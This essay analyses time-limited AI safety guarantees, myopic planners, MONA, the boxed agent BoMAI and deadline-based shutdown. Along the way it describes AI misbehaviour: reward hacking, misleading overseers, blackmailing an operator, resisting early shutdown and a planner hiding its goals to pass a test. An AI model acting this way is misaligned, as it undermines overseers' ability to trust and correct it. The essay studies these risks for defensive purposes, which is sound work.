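# Does exploiting a verification horizon require goals that extend past it?

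## Time-limited safety guarantees and the question they raise

A time-limited safety guarantee is a proof that an AI system will not cause certain harms before a fixed end time, or a calculated upper bound on the probability that it will. Engineers already routinely prove that the controllers of some simpler machines, such as robots, drones and aircraft, meet formal safety requirements. Several research proposals would extend this practice to much more capable AI. In these designs, an AI proposes a plan, a separate program checks it against a mathematical description of the world, and the plan goes ahead only if it passes.

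Safety checks on an AI's plan often cover a limited period, so a plan can pass and still cause harm afterward. The danger may depend especially on whether the AI that made the plan gives any weight to what happens after that period.

### A guaranteed-safe system and its three parts

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general design for AI systems that come with a quantitative safety guarantee, which it calls guaranteed safe. The design has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification is a formal statement of what the system must not bring about, or may bring about only with low probability. The verifier is a program that determines whether the system meets the specification according to the world model, and produces evidence that other people can check.

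A controller might decide every five minutes how much power each station on a regional grid should produce. Its world model describes how demand, wind and sunshine change over the day, how much current each line can carry before it overheats, and how often generators fail. If engineers can't put a probability on something, such as how factory managers will respond to a price rise, the model can contain a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier has to show that the specification holds for every one of them. The specification might be that the probability of a blackout in the next 24 hours stays below one in 10,000. The controller runs if the verifier can establish that bound; otherwise, a simpler backup controller takes over.

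In the formal version, a policy π (the controller) turns the history of observations and actions into a probability distribution over the next action. A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification assigns each pair (π, m) a number between 0 and 1, which in the grid example is the probability that 24 hours pass without a blackout. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a range that people have declared acceptable, here above 0.9999. The guarantee is always relative to m, so a blackout can still happen despite a flawless proof if the model leaves out a way for the grid to fail.

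Dalrymple and colleagues also rank verifiers by strength, from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a proof concise enough for a human to read and check. They count only levels 8 and above as strong. Level 9 requires a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which means that the true probability, relative to the world model, never exceeds the verifier's figure.

This definition sets no end time. It requires the world model to cover all future effects relevant to the specification, but a specification about the next 24 hours makes effects in hour 25 irrelevant, so a time-limited certificate can satisfy the definition. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend such limits for practical reasons. An operator can deploy a system for a finite period and, unless it passes verification again by the end, shut it down or move it to a safe mode. Verification is then easier because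 it has to cover less of the future. They add that shutting a system down is not always safe, as with the controller of a self-driving car on the road, so the design needs a trustworthy backup.

### The British programme

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) turned these ideas into a funding programme at ARIA, the United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The programme centred on a "gatekeeper", an AI tasked with understanding the real-world consequences of another AI's actions and keeping that AI within agreed limits. Suggested early demonstrations included balancing an electricity grid. One objective in the programme's machine-learning area was to develop methods for training controllers that achieve "domain-specific, finite-horizon safety guarantees", with a backup controller for when verification of the main one fails.

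The certificates in Dalrymple's plan are typically statements that if condition A holds at time t₀, then the probability that condition B holds at time t₁ lies within a given range. For the grid, A might be that all lines are in service and reserves are above some level at midnight, and B that no customer has lost power between then and the following midnight. B covers the whole day because a condition on the grid's state at t₁ alone could also be met by a grid that collapsed at noon and recovered by evening.

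The programme has since changed. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), an interview with Dalrymple, announced that the agency had stopped choosing a team for the second phase of the machine-learning area. Frontier models had improved faster than Dalrymple expected, and many of the capabilities the team would have developed now seemed likely to arrive without it. In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the second version of the thesis, the new programme director, Ammann, confirmed that the agency had cancelled the area and moved its £18 million to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Ammann also judged timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to end in late 2027.

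So the objective that included finite-horizon guarantees has lost its dedicated funding. Much of the technical approach remains. Ammann still describes specifications in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what happens and when, and systems that combine a main controller, a monitor and a backup. These specifications can include a deadline but don't have to. The case for a deadline therefore needs a basis other than one agency's plans.

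### Why the guarantees stop

One reason is that errors in the world model accumulate, as a simple calculation by Dalrymple and colleagues shows. Suppose the verifier has proved that a policy meets its specification over n steps according to the model, and that at each step the model is wrong with probability at most ε, given that it has been right so far. The model is then right at the first step with probability at least 1 − ε, at the first two with probability at least (1 − ε)², and at all n with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The proof applies whenever the model is right throughout, so the policy meets its specification in the real world with at least that last probability.

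With ε = 0.001, a model that goes wrong at most once in a thousand steps on average, the bound falls as follows:

| Steps (n) | Time on the example grid | Guaranteed probability, (1 − 0.001)ⁿ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 hours 20 minutes | 90.5% |
| 288 | 24 hours | 75.0% |
| 1,000 | about 3.5 days | 36.8% |

A 24-hour guarantee on the example grid therefore gives only 75 percent confidence, even if the proof is certain within the model. Raising that to 99.99 percent would require the chance of a model error at each step to be below about one in three million.

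These figures are lower bounds, and the real grid may do much better, because many errors in a model are harmless. The safety that anyone can guarantee still shrinks with time. But assuming a constant ε is probably optimistic. Dalrymple and colleagues expect conditions to drift away from those in which people built and tested a system, and they note that powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations. If the error rate rises over time, the bound falls faster than in the table.

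A modeller can respond by building the uncertainty into the world model, as the same authors recommend. The certificate then remains valid, but its upper bound on the probability of harm tends to grow with the length of the period and eventually becomes too high to be useful. Dalrymple therefore preferred early applications that are "predictable in principle", meaning that small differences in the starting conditions do not make the forecast unreliable.

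*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) shows that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility, the property of letting people correct it or shut it down. If such a program existed, we could use it to find out whether any computer program P ever stops. We would build an agent that runs P, commits one forbidden act if P stops, and otherwise does nothing. Checking whether this agent ever violates corrigibility would then show whether P stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine this for all programs (the halting problem), so the corrigibility checker cannot exist.

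A fixed horizon removes this obstacle. To find out whether an agent misbehaves within H steps, a checker can simulate those steps. Nayebi calls the finite-horizon case a "decidable island" and proves that a randomised check takes time polynomial in the size of the agent and its environment, provided that H is also polynomially bounded. Nayebi defines a safe agent as one with zero probability of misbehaving within H steps, but the test in the proof checks for less. It runs the simulation repeatedly and declares the agent safe if the estimated rate of misbehaviour is below one quarter, so an agent that misbehaved in one run out of twenty would usually pass. Sampling of this kind catches frequent misbehaviour with few runs, but it falls well short of a level 9 bound, and ruling out a one-in-a-million failure this way would take millions of runs.

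Real computers have finite memory, and limits of this kind can make an agent's safety decidable, though checking it may take a very long simulation. *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) examines agents that can run programs as tools. It caps the number of entries an agent can hold in its context, the size of each entry, and the running time of each tool. Safety then becomes decidable, given a list of dangerous programs that a computer can check against. The agent has only finitely many possible contexts, so every run must either stop or start repeating itself, and a long enough simulation will show whether the agent is safe. The paper's upper bound on the number of contexts is (B + 3)ᴸ for L entries with values up to B, so with ten entries and values up to 7, the simulation could need up to ten billion rounds.

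Franco and Gershenson prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete even for a verifier that can read the agent's full description, so computer scientists generally believe that no fast algorithm can solve it in the worst case. This is compatible with Nayebi's result because Franco and Gershenson cap memory, which still allows runs of exponential length, while Nayebi caps the number of steps directly, and that short horizon makes checking fast.

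The same paper uses a simple example to show the limitation of a time-limited guarantee. Suppose a dangerous program finishes its work within s steps, and a copy of it idles for s steps before doing the same thing. A test that compares behaviour over s steps will not reveal that the copy is dangerous. Similarly, if P stops at step H + 1, an H-step check of Nayebi's agent finds nothing wrong.

The undecidability results apply to a checker that must give a correct answer for every agent. A developer can instead refuse to deploy anything without a proof, and for some systems, proofs with no end date exist. Ammann gives Lyapunov functions as the standard example of a compact certificate. For a power grid, such a function would be a quantity resembling energy that always falls after a disturbance, so the grid must settle back to normal operation. Such a proof covers all future time within the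 model, but not errors in the model itself, so model error seems the harder of the two limits to overcome.

### The window, the horizon and three kinds of later harm

The *verified window* is the period, from the start of a plan to a fixed end time, over which a checker has shown that the safety specification holds. The *planning horizon* is how far ahead a planner counts outcomes when it chooses a plan. The checker determines the window and the planner's objective determines the horizon, so either can be longer. For example, a grid controller with a 24-hour certificate might be scored only on today's fuel bill or on the whole year's revenue. If an operator renews the certificate every hour, the window also moves, which complicates the comparison. A *short-sighted* or *myopic* planner gives no weight to outcomes beyond a short planning horizon, which in the extreme case ends at its next action.

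*Later harm* is harm that occurs after the verified window ends. It can happen in three ways, and the grid controller with its 24-hour window illustrates all of them.

Suppose first that the controller's score is the monthly revenue of a company that owns gas-fired power stations. A shortage on the third day would push prices up, so the controller runs down the grid's reserves in time to cause one. This is *aimed harm*, which the planner causes because it values something the harm leads to after the window. If the score stopped counting revenue at the end of the first day, the controller would no longer have this reason to cause the shortage.

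Now suppose that the controller counts only today's fuel costs. The cheapest plan runs an old transformer so hot that it fails after 20 hours, and the verifier rejects it. The next cheapest plan runs the transformer slightly cooler, so that it fails after 30 hours. This plan passes, and the controller adopts it. The controller gives no weight to hour 30 and gains nothing from the failure. But it chose this plan only because the failure came late enough to pass the check; without the check, it would have chosen the 20-hour plan. This is *harm delayed by the check*, meaning later harm in a plan that was chosen because the check rejected similar plans with earlier harm.

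The same cost-cutting controller might instead meet the evening peak with hydroelectric power because water is the cheapest source. Two days later, the reservoir is too low to meet demand on a cold morning. No cheaper plan had failed the check, so the controller would have made the same choice without it. This is *incidental harm*, meaning harm whose timing played no part in the choice of plan.

Real cases can mix these. The revenue-seeking controller might have preferred to cause a shortage on the first day and moved it to the third only because the verifier blocked the earlier one. The harm would then be both deliberate and delayed by the check.

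People use the word "exploit" for all three. In ordinary speech, to exploit a loophole is to use it on purpose, as in aimed harm. Engineers also say that an optimisation process exploits a flaw in a test when it merely ends up with solutions that the test fails to catch, as with the transformer. More loosely still, a plan exploits the end of the window if its harm happens to come afterwards, as with the reservoir. Much of the dispute depends on which sense a writer means. If only aimed harm counts, then by definition exploiting a verification horizon requires a goal that extends past it. If the transformer counts too, the definition doesn't settle the question, and one has to ask how often such cases arise and how bad they are.

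The argument that the gap is harmless, one form of which is called the time-bounded optimization thesis, begins with the premise that a planner ranks plans by the outcomes it counts. If all of those outcomes fall inside the verified window, nothing that happens later can raise a plan's score, so the planner has no reason to cause harm after the window. That period is unverified, but no capable planner is working to make it worse.

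A planner with no reason to cause later harm also has no reason to avoid it. It will accept any amount of damage next week for a small gain today. The check removes plans that cause harm early, so the harmful plans that pass are those that cause it late. The planner may therefore choose a plan that leads to a delayed disaster, even though it gave that disaster no weight.

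## The argument that a short-sighted planner has no motive to cause later harm

A planner has a motive to cause an event if the event leads to something that raises the planner's score. This requires no desires or awareness, so even a simple search program can have motives of this kind. The argument that a short-sighted planner has no motive to cause later harm runs as follows, with T as the end of its planning horizon:

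1. The planner ranks plans only by outcomes up to time T.
2. An event after T cannot change any outcome up to T, so it cannot change the ranking.
3. The planner therefore never gives up anything before T to bring about an event after T.
4. If the verified window lasts at least until T, all later harm happens after T, so the planner never gives up anything to bring it about.

To put this formally, let x(t) be the state of the world at time t. A plan p leads to a sequence of states x(0), x(1), x(2) and so on, which may be partly random. Premise 1 means that the plan's score has the form

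J(p) = E[u(x(0), x(1), …, x(T))]

where u is some function and E stands for the expected value. Suppose that plans p and q lead to the same states up to T with the same probabilities, but q causes a blackout six hours after T. Then J(p) = J(q), because the blackout appears nowhere in the formula. If q also burned slightly more fuel before T, and u counted fuel costs, q would score lower and the planner would reject it, however much money the blackout might make for somebody.

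Much of the argument's appeal is that u can be any function. Nobody has to give the planner good values, or even know what its values are, as long as they don't extend past T. The planner can also be extremely capable, because better foresight would let it predict more of what happens after T but give it no reason to prefer one later outcome to another. When two plans tie, the planner may pick either, so it could still choose the blackout by chance.

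Step 4 fails if the horizon is longer than the window, as it was for the grid controller scored on monthly revenue.

### Causal influence diagrams and control incentives

In a complicated system, it can be hard to tell whether an outcome affects the score by some indirect route. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) presents a graphical test for this. The test uses *causal influence diagrams*, which are nodes joined by arrows, with no loops. Decision nodes stand for the agent's choices, utility nodes for the quantities that make up its score, and structure nodes for everything else in the model. An arrow means that one node directly affects another. An arrow into a decision node shows what the agent can observe when it decides. No arrows lead out of utility nodes.

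One of their examples is a system that recommends posts to a user. In its simplest form, the diagram has three nodes: the posts that the system shows (the decision), the user's opinion, and the user's clicks (the utility). Posts affect clicks directly, and also indirectly by changing the user's opinion:

posts → clicks

posts → opinion → clicks

Roughly, an agent has a *control incentive* over a variable if it could score higher by controlling that variable. Formally, let U be the agent's total utility, X the variable, and X_d the value X would take if the agent made decision d. Suppose X takes the value X_d while the agent's actual decision affects everything else as usual. If this changes the expected value of U for every optimal policy, given what the agent has observed, then the agent has a control incentive over X.

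In a made-up example, political posts make the user angry. An angry user clicks on 60 percent of political posts, a calm user clicks on 40 percent, and both click on 50 percent of apolitical posts. The best policy is to show political posts, which gets a click rate of 60 percent. The test for a control incentive over opinion keeps the political posts but gives the user the opinion they would have had after seeing apolitical ones. The user is then calm, and the click rate drops to 40 percent. So the system has a control incentive over the user's opinion, and making the user angry is part of how it gets clicks.

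Next, we add a node for how the user votes next year, with an arrow from opinion to vote and no arrow out of vote. Changing the vote while holding everything else fixed leaves the click rate at 60 percent, so the system has no control incentive over the vote.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows a control incentive over X if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node. If no path leads from the decision to X, the decision cannot change X, so X_d is the same as X. If no path leads from X to utility, changing X does not affect utility. In both cases, the expected utility stays the same, so there is no control incentive. When the full path does exist, it shows only that an incentive is possible. For example, if anger had no effect on clicks, the path through opinion would still be in the diagram, but the system would gain nothing by influencing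 opinion.

Premise 2 is a special case of this rule. If all of a planner's utility nodes come before T, no path can lead from an event after T to any of them, because causes come before their effects. The planner therefore has no control incentive over anything after T.

Aimed harm requires a reason, however, which is not quite the same as a control incentive. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) explains that intention concerns why an agent chose its policy, while a control incentive concerns whether optimal policies would benefit or suffer from control over a variable. It also proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a directed path leads from that outcome to the agent's utility. The absence of such a path therefore rules out aimed harm, whether it is defined by intention or by a control incentive.

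The recommender in the example still changes the vote, because it shows political posts that anger the user, and the anger affects how they vote. Everitt and colleagues state that control incentives exclude such side effects, even when every optimal policy produces them.

The diagrams also suggest how to remove an unwanted incentive by changing the score. Designers could reward the recommender for clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. Changing the user's opinion would then not increase the reward. But the predictions must reflect those original preferences. Training the model on people whose opinions earlier posts had already changed can reintroduce the influence.

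### MONA

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. They wanted to prevent reward hacking, where a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Some hacks take several steps. For example, an agent that writes both a program and its tests can first write tests that are too simple, then a poor program that passes them.

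MONA stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". Let rᵢ be the reward at step i, and let γ be a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The methods differ in what the action at step i should maximise:

| Training method | Quantity to maximise at step i |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | rᵢ + E[γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …], up to the last step |
| One-step (myopic) training | rᵢ |
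| MONA | rᵢ + Aᵢ |

One-step training is the same as ordinary training with γ set to zero. On its own, it would produce an agent that is poor at any task where the benefits come late. MONA therefore adds an approval score, Aᵢ, which is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's future prospects. The overseer must give this score without seeing the action's consequences. The agent can learn to take useful first steps, but only if the overseer can recognise that they are useful.

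Theorem 3.1 of the paper concerns an agent's incentives when it acts at step i. Its action leads to state sᵢ, which leads to sᵢ₊₁, and so on. An agent in ordinary reinforcement learning has a control incentive over all of these states and their rewards. A MONA agent has a control incentive over sᵢ, the immediate reward and the approval score, but not over any later state or reward.

The proof applies the path rule. In ordinary training, every later reward is a utility node, and the path from the action to each of them runs through the states in between:

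action i → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → later state → its reward

In MONA's diagram, the later rewards are no longer utility nodes. The action still affects the later states, but no path leads from those states to a utility node. In the testing example, the agent gains nothing at the first step from making the second step easier. In experiments with such an environment, ordinary agents learned to make the second step easier, but MONA agents did not.

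The theorem does not remove the agent's incentive to mislead the overseer about where an action will lead. It also depends heavily on how the overseer sets the approval score. Farquhar and colleagues consider a range of methods, which become less safe as the score depends more on what the agent achieves. The overseer might predict how useful an action will be, or delegate the prediction to a market. But traders might notice that a trick will earn a high reward and bet on it, and the overseer would then approve the trick without understanding it. At the extreme, the overseer waits for the whole plan to finish and scores the first action by the result. This adds a path from later states to the approval score and turns MONA back into ordinary reinforcement learning. A follow-up, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), studies how the quality of oversight affects safety.

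Farquhar and colleagues also prove that MONA finds a policy that is optimal for the whole task if the approval score equals the future reward that the agent would expect to earn by acting optimally from then on. They offer this as evidence that short-sighted training need not make an agent less capable. But if the best long-run way to earn reward is a hack, these ideal scores would lead a MONA agent to carry out the hack one step at a time, with no control incentive over any later state. The foresight would come entirely from the approval scores. A real overseer would probably refuse to approve a hack that they recognised, so much of MONA's safety has to come from the overseer's judgement rather than from Theorem 3.1.

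MONA can also count rewards from the next M steps instead of only one. This gives the agent more foresight but complicates the argument, because the horizon moves forward as the agent acts. At step i, the agent's score depends partly on what it will do at step i + 1. By then it will be looking one step further ahead, so its choice will depend on a reward outside its horizon at step i. The agent can therefore have an indirect interest in rewards that it doesn't yet count. Farquhar and colleagues think the effects are hard to predict but probably more benign than those of ordinary training. The four-step argument avoids this problem only because its T stays fixed.

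### An agent in a sealed room

A designer who relies on the argument has to make sure that nothing after T can affect the score. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) proposes a way to do this. Its agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. The agent tries to maximise its total reward for the current episode, which has a time limit. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent gets no reward for the remaining steps.

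The agent can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, and by then it has received all its rewards for the episode. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, a later version of the work, therefore describe the agent as having no incentive to shape the outside world. An agent without this limit could have a strong incentive to do so. The *instrumental convergence thesis*, which they take from Stephen Omohundro, is that agents with almost any goal are likely to seek power, because power helps them achieve it. An agent that maximises reward over its whole lifetime might do best by seizing control of its own rewards and removing anyone who could interfere. BoMAI would gain such power only after receiving all its rewards for the episode, so it could not use the power to increase them.

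The causal diagram of this arrangement contains no path from the agent's actions through the outside world to the current episode's rewards. Cohen and colleagues warn that this does not guarantee good behaviour, because the agent plans with a model of the world that it has to learn, and that model may not match the diagram. For example, the agent might learn to treat its reward as the number in a certain memory cell instead of the number that the operator typed. If the two have always agreed, the agent can't tell from experience which is correct. An agent using the memory-cell model could expect to gain reward by tricking the operator into starting an outside process that would later change the stored number.

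Cohen and colleagues try to make such models less likely by favouring world models that use little memory during an episode. A model that uses ℓ memory cells gets an initial weight proportional to β to the power ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. With β = 0.01, ten extra cells reduce the weight by a factor of 10²⁰. Memory use between episodes is not penalised, so a model can treat the outside world as frozen during an episode and account for any changes afterwards. A model in which outside events affect the current rewards has to track those events as they happen, which should take more memory.

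They call a world model *benign* if the rewards it predicts for an episode do not depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode caused. Their main safety theorem is that, as β approaches zero, the probability that the agent eventually plans only with benign models approaches 1. The agent is still useful, since they also prove that it eventually earns at least as much reward per episode, on average, as a human mentor whom it consults less and less often.

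The proofs need strong assumptions. The true environment must be among the models that the agent considers, which means the agent needs far too much computation to run in practice. Every sufficiently accurate model that is not benign must also use more memory than the true model. As evidence, Cohen and colleagues found that memory use grew with the size of the environment among the better programs on a public leaderboard of reinforcement-learning tasks. That supports the general idea that larger systems take more memory to model, but it does not directly test the assumption. The proofs also assume that nobody has tampered with the computer.

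The theorem also sets no limit on how many episodes must pass before the agent's models become benign. For the early period, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent should quickly learn that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. This seems plausible, especially if the mentor demonstrates early that opening the door has this effect, but they have not proved it.

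Cohen and colleagues also discuss blackmail. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gave it high rewards, and it would have no reason to call off the threat afterwards. The operator's fear of the damage could affect the agent's score, even though the damage itself could not. They reply that the agent can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by leaving the room and doing nothing. This answer is reasonable for a sealed room if the operator recognises the threat, but it would not work for a controller with direct access to a power grid.

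### The time-bounded optimization thesis and the shutdown timer

A system that runs a power grid can't operate from a sealed room, and Dalrymple's early plans relied on time limits in the reward function instead. Dalrymple, writing online as davidad, listed four hypotheses behind a forerunner of the Safeguarded AI programme in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. One was the *time-bounded optimization thesis*, which holds that developers can put time limits on reinforcement learning "such that high-performing agents avoid lock-in". Lock-in is a situation that people cannot later reverse, such as permanent control by the AI. Dalrymple was "pretty confident" of the thesis, but has since described the draft as largely outdated.

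The draft suggested that the limit for the system making the overall plans might be decades. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an explanation by Kolly and Segerie that Dalrymple proofread, gives much shorter examples of a week for that system and a minute for the narrower systems that carry out its tasks. People could then start again if they disliked the results. A planner with a 20-year horizon, however, could profit from harm at any point in those 20 years. Because errors in a world model accumulate, a useful certificate is unlikely to cover such a long period, so the verified window would probably end well before the planner's horizon.

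Under the time limit Kolly and Segerie describe, the reward turns negative after a deadline unless the agent has stopped and moved to a shutdown state. Dalrymple worked out the details in response to computer scientist Stuart Russell's well-known remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Russell meant that even a robot with a harmless task has a reason to resist being switched off. Dalrymple answered that a robot can still fetch the coffee today if it will be dead tomorrow. If its rewards run out tonight, it loses nothing by shutting down then.

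Suppose a task lasts τ steps and the reward at each step lies between a minimum m and a maximum M. At the deadline, the agent gets 0 if it has shut down and a penalty of τ(M − m)C if it hasn't, where C is greater than 1. Dalrymple proves that if some policy is certain to shut down on time, an optimal agent does so with probability at least 1 − 1/C.

For example, a laundry-folding robot might work for 600 seconds and earn between 0 and 1 each second. With C = 100, the penalty for missing the deadline is 60,000. A policy that misses it 2 percent of the time loses 1,200 on average, twice the 600 the robot could earn at most. The robot would do better to earn nothing and shut down on time. The same reasoning rules out any policy that misses the deadline more than 1 percent of the time, because its average penalty would exceed 600.

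The planner's deadline works like a timer rather than a shutdown button. With a button, an agent may have a reason to stop people from pressing it, or to make them press it, depending on which outcome scores higher. Researchers have found it hard to design an agent that does neither. A deadline arrives whatever the agent does, so there is nothing for the agent to manipulate. The drawback is that people have no say in when the agent stops.

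The agent can still have a reason to protect itself before the deadline. Dalrymple considers a laundry robot with a ten-minute limit that could make itself safe from interference in two minutes. This would take up a fifth of its working time, so it might be worth doing if the robot thought there was more than a one in five chance that someone would otherwise switch it off early. Taking over the world would presumably take much longer than ten minutes, so the robot would have no reason to start. For an agent with no time limit, even a tiny chance of shutdown could put an enormous amount of future reward at risk, which could justify extreme precautions.

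The proof assumes that the agent can shut down with certainty, which no real machine can quite do. An agent that doubted that its off switch or clock worked might build a second system to make sure it was off by the deadline. A larger C guarantees a higher probability of shutdown, but it also makes such precautions more worthwhile. Dalrymple guessed that with a moderate penalty, the gain would usually be too small to justify the effort of building another system. This guess depends on precautions taking a lot of effort, which may not hold for an agent that can easily copy itself or write new programs.

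### Side effects and the planner's real goals

None of these results limits what a short-sighted planner's actions do after T. In MONA's diagram, arrows still run from each action to all the states that follow. Turning off a controller with the shutdown timer does not cool a transformer that is already overheating. BoMAI's operator leaves the room with the agent's advice, which earned a reward for seeming convincing, whether or not it was correct. Cohen and colleagues do not regard this as dangerous, because people can find the fault and ask again. That is fair for a failed proof or a disappointing research proposal, but less reassuring for advice whose faults show up only after many people have acted on it.

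Leaving side effects out of the definition of an incentive is also open to dispute. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) uses a broader definition that includes accidental effects. It traces the narrower definition to an assumption that accidental effects are generally more innocuous than those an agent has a direct incentive to cause. Whether that assumption holds depends on how much harm each kind of effect does in practice, which no theorem about paths in a diagram can establish.

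Premise 1 can also fail. A search program that calculates J(p) for every plan satisfies it by construction, because the formula stops at T. But limiting a neural network's training rewards to the period before T does not guarantee that its goals stop there too. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA removes only the incentive that comes from reinforcement learning, and that a model might pursue reward hacks for other reasons, such as a "character" its developers gave it. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines models whose goals extend beyond the episode they were trained on. Such a model could have a motive to cause later harm even if every reward in its training came before T.

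## How later harm can arise without any goal past the verified window

A short-sighted planner may have no motive to cause later harm, but its actions still have side effects. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a robot that kicks a credit card under the fridge while crossing a room, because its designers never thought to penalise kicking credit cards.

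Turner, drawing on earlier work by Dario Amodei and colleagues, attributes side effects to indifference. An objective that covers one aspect of the environment may give no weight to the others, so an agent may cause major disruption for a tiny advantage in its task. The agent need not be malicious or unaware of the harm. Turner discusses Marvin Minsky's story of an AI that turns the whole planet into computers to prove a mathematical conjecture. Such an AI might correctly predict that people would object, but this would not change its behavior unless their objections made a proof less likely. Some side effects are also irreversible. If a factory robot breaks expensive equipment because of a badly written objective, its designers can correct the objective, but that won't undo the damage.

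To a short-sighted planner, everything after the horizon is one of these neglected aspects, and a time-limited check can change which side effects occur.

### Four plans and a check

Suppose a planner counts gains up to day 30 and can choose among three plans:

| Plan | Gain by day 30 | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | on day 20 |
| B | 9 | on day 40 |
| C | 6 | none |

With no check, the planner picks A. A 30-day check rejects A, so the planner picks B. A 60-day check rejects both A and B, which leaves C.

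The 30-day check therefore moved the harm from day 20 to day 40, although the planner gives no weight to day 40. It would still choose B if B's harm came on day 31 or day 400, or never came. It would also choose B if, instead of facing a check, it subtracted a large penalty for any harm before day 30. Chess programs with a limited search depth similarly push unavoidable losses beyond that depth (the "horizon effect").

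To state the general condition, let E be the highest gain inside the window among plans that do harm there. Let L be the highest gain inside the window among plans whose harm comes only later, and N the highest among plans that do no harm. If the check works perfectly, there are four possibilities:

| Best gains inside the window | Choice without a check | Choice with the check |
|---|---|---|
| E > L > N | early harm | late harm (delayed by the check) |
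| E > N > L | early harm | no harm |
| L is highest | late harm | late harm (incidental) |
| N is highest | no harm | no harm |

Once the check is in place, the planner causes later harm whenever L is greater than N, meaning that the best plan with late harm does better inside the window than the best harmless plan. Events after the window don't affect this comparison.

If L equals N, the planner may pick either plan. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) proves a similar result about language models. It splits the reward that designers want into a part they train for and a part they leave out. If a model has settled on one action, but another is just as good on the trained part and better on the missing part, its policy is optimal in training and strictly worse than it could be overall. For example, a model rewarded for correct answers may ignore instructions about their format, even when following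 them wouldn't reduce its reward. Ties are easy to fix if someone can predict the later effects, since the planner can then use those effects as a tie-breaker.

When L exceeds N, the remedy requires giving something up. How often that happens depends on whether delaying a harm sacrifices less than avoiding it, and in many physical systems it probably does. Suppose the transformer in the grid example fails after 600/x hours when run at x percent above its rated load, and each extra percent saves some fuel. At 30 percent it fails after 20 hours, and at 20 percent after 30 hours. A 24-hour check rules out running it at 25 percent or more above the rated load. A controller that can adjust the load in steps of a tenth of a percent will choose 24.9 percent, and the transformer will fail about six minutes after the window ends. With a 48-hour check, it would fail shortly after hour 48.

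When a single setting controls both the gain and when the harm occurs, a good optimiser will choose a value that places the harm just past the end of the window. The check did not add a failure, since the transformer would have failed sooner without it. The delay helps if engineers use the time to find the fault, but it could do harm if they trust the certificate and stop looking.

### A behavioural test for longer goals

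A fourth plan, D, gains 4 by day 30 and another 20 afterwards by causing harm on day 40. The other plans gain nothing after day 30. D scores 4, the lowest of the four, if the planner stops counting on day 30, and 24, the highest, if it counts up to day 60. Both B and D pass a 30-day check and do harm on day 40, but only a planner with goals past day 30 picks D over B.

This suggests a test for goals that extend past the window. Among the plans that pass the check, a short-sighted planner picks the one with the highest score J up to time T. If a planner picks a plan when another available plan has a higher J, it is not maximising J. A planner that gives up gains inside the window for the sake of something after it therefore has a longer goal. The planner that chooses D gives up five units by day 30, and only the 20 units that come later could make up for that loss.

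The absence of such a sacrifice is much weaker evidence about a planner's goals, because a planner may care about later gains but not enough to make the sacrifice. Suppose a planner multiplies later gains by a weight w. It then gives D a score of 4 + 20w, which exceeds B's score of 9 only if w is greater than 0.25, so a planner with a weight of 0.2 picks B. If D's later gain were 100 instead of 20, the threshold would fall to 0.05, and the same planner would pick D.

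A tester should therefore vary the later gain and keep everything before day 30 the same. A short-sighted planner will not change its choice, whatever it values inside the window. This test also guards against a false alarm, because a planner might choose D for some feature of its first 30 days that the tester has not measured. If the planner returns to B when it learns that the later gain has vanished, such a feature cannot explain why it chose D. Real planners also make mistakes, so one odd choice is weak evidence, but repeated sacrifices in the same direction are hard to explain as errors.

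The test can still miss two kinds of planner with longer goals. One recognises the test and picks B to hide its goal. The other never has to give up any gain by day 30 to pursue its goal. If D gained 9 by day 30 instead of 4, for example, this planner could choose D, and its behaviour up to day 30 would be consistent with a short horizon.

The test also does not find harmful plans. An inspector who looked only for unexplained sacrifices would approve plan B, even though its harm on day 40 could be as bad as plan D's.

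### Running down a stock

In the four-plan example, the harms were part of the plans. A finite horizon can also create harm by giving a planner a reason to use up things that people will need later.

A planner manages a fish stock of 100 units that grows by 10 percent each period. It wants the largest total harvest by the end of the second period and puts no value on what is left. Each unit it leaves alone grows to 1.1 units after one period and 1.21 after two, so the planner waits two periods, then harvests all 121 units and leaves nothing. It could have taken 10 units a period indefinitely, but that would have brought in only 20 by the deadline.

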